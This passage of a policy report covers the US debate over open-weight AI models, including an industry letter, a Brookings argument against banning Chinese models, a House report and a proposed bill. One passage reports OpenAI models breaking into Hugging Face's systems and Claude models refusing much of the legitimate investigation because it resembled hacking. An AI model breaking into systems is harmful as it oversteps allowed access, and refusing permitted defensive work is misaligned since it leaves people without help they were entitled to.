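In July, before the House report, more than 200 companies and organisations signed a letter defending open-weight models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes the text and lists the signatories, among them Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia, DoorDash, Cohere and Interconnects. They argue that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without paying frontier prices for every task, and let customers keep control of their data and avoid depending on one provider.

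The letter concedes that developers can't recall published weights and that modified versions are difficult to trace. It responds that defenders need capable models too, and that more people can look for faults in an open model than in a closed one. It warns against premature restrictions but doesn't mention Chinese models, so a signatory could support keeping Qwen out of federal contracts without contradicting the letter.

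Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) opposes a ban on Chinese models. It argues that a ban would weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation, and compares it to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices and reduced choice. It also describes how a Chinese open-weight model helped an American company. When OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed Claude models, but they refused much of the work because it resembled hacking. Hugging Face worked out what had happened with help from a compressed version of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

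Free models that run on ordinary hardware can also work without a reliable internet connection, and local developers can adapt them without asking permission. The Ugandan chatbot's developers could start from a capable model without paying to train one, but their users also received Beijing's account of China. Taking Qwen away would remove the bias, but the developers might then be unable to offer the chatbot unless another cheap model worked as well in the same languages.

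In August, Brookings dismissed the alleged security threats as having little or no supporting evidence. Cohere's test and the House report have since added some evidence, though hardly enough to show that Alibaba designed Qwen to harm its users.

### American alternatives

Both sides want more American open models. The committees examined whether American companies had to choose between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). In a recent ranking cited in the full report, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models. If the alternatives are that much weaker, a restriction on Qwen would hurt companies more and give them more reason to look for ways around it.

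The ATOM Project seeks American funding to close this gap. Lambert, who then worked on Ai2's competing models, also thought distrust of Qwen's secret training data gave Western developers an opportunity. But an American model whose training data is also secret, such as Meta's Llama, would leave buyers with much the same uncertainty about hidden behaviour. A model with public training data would be easier to check, wherever it came from.

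The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, introduced by Representative Gabe Evans, takes a milder approach than the House chairmen. It would direct the Commerce Department to help American open models overcome barriers to adoption and to assess risks such as censorship and weak safeguards in models from "foreign adversaries". The bill passed a House subcommittee on 1 September, according to the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans (2026), whose description of it mentions no ban on Chinese models.

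The department would also have to publish a comparison of how widely people use foreign and American models. Raw Hub downloads would be a poor basis for that comparison. The department could learn more by asking American companies which models they run and how long each would take to replace, as the House committees asked DoorDash.
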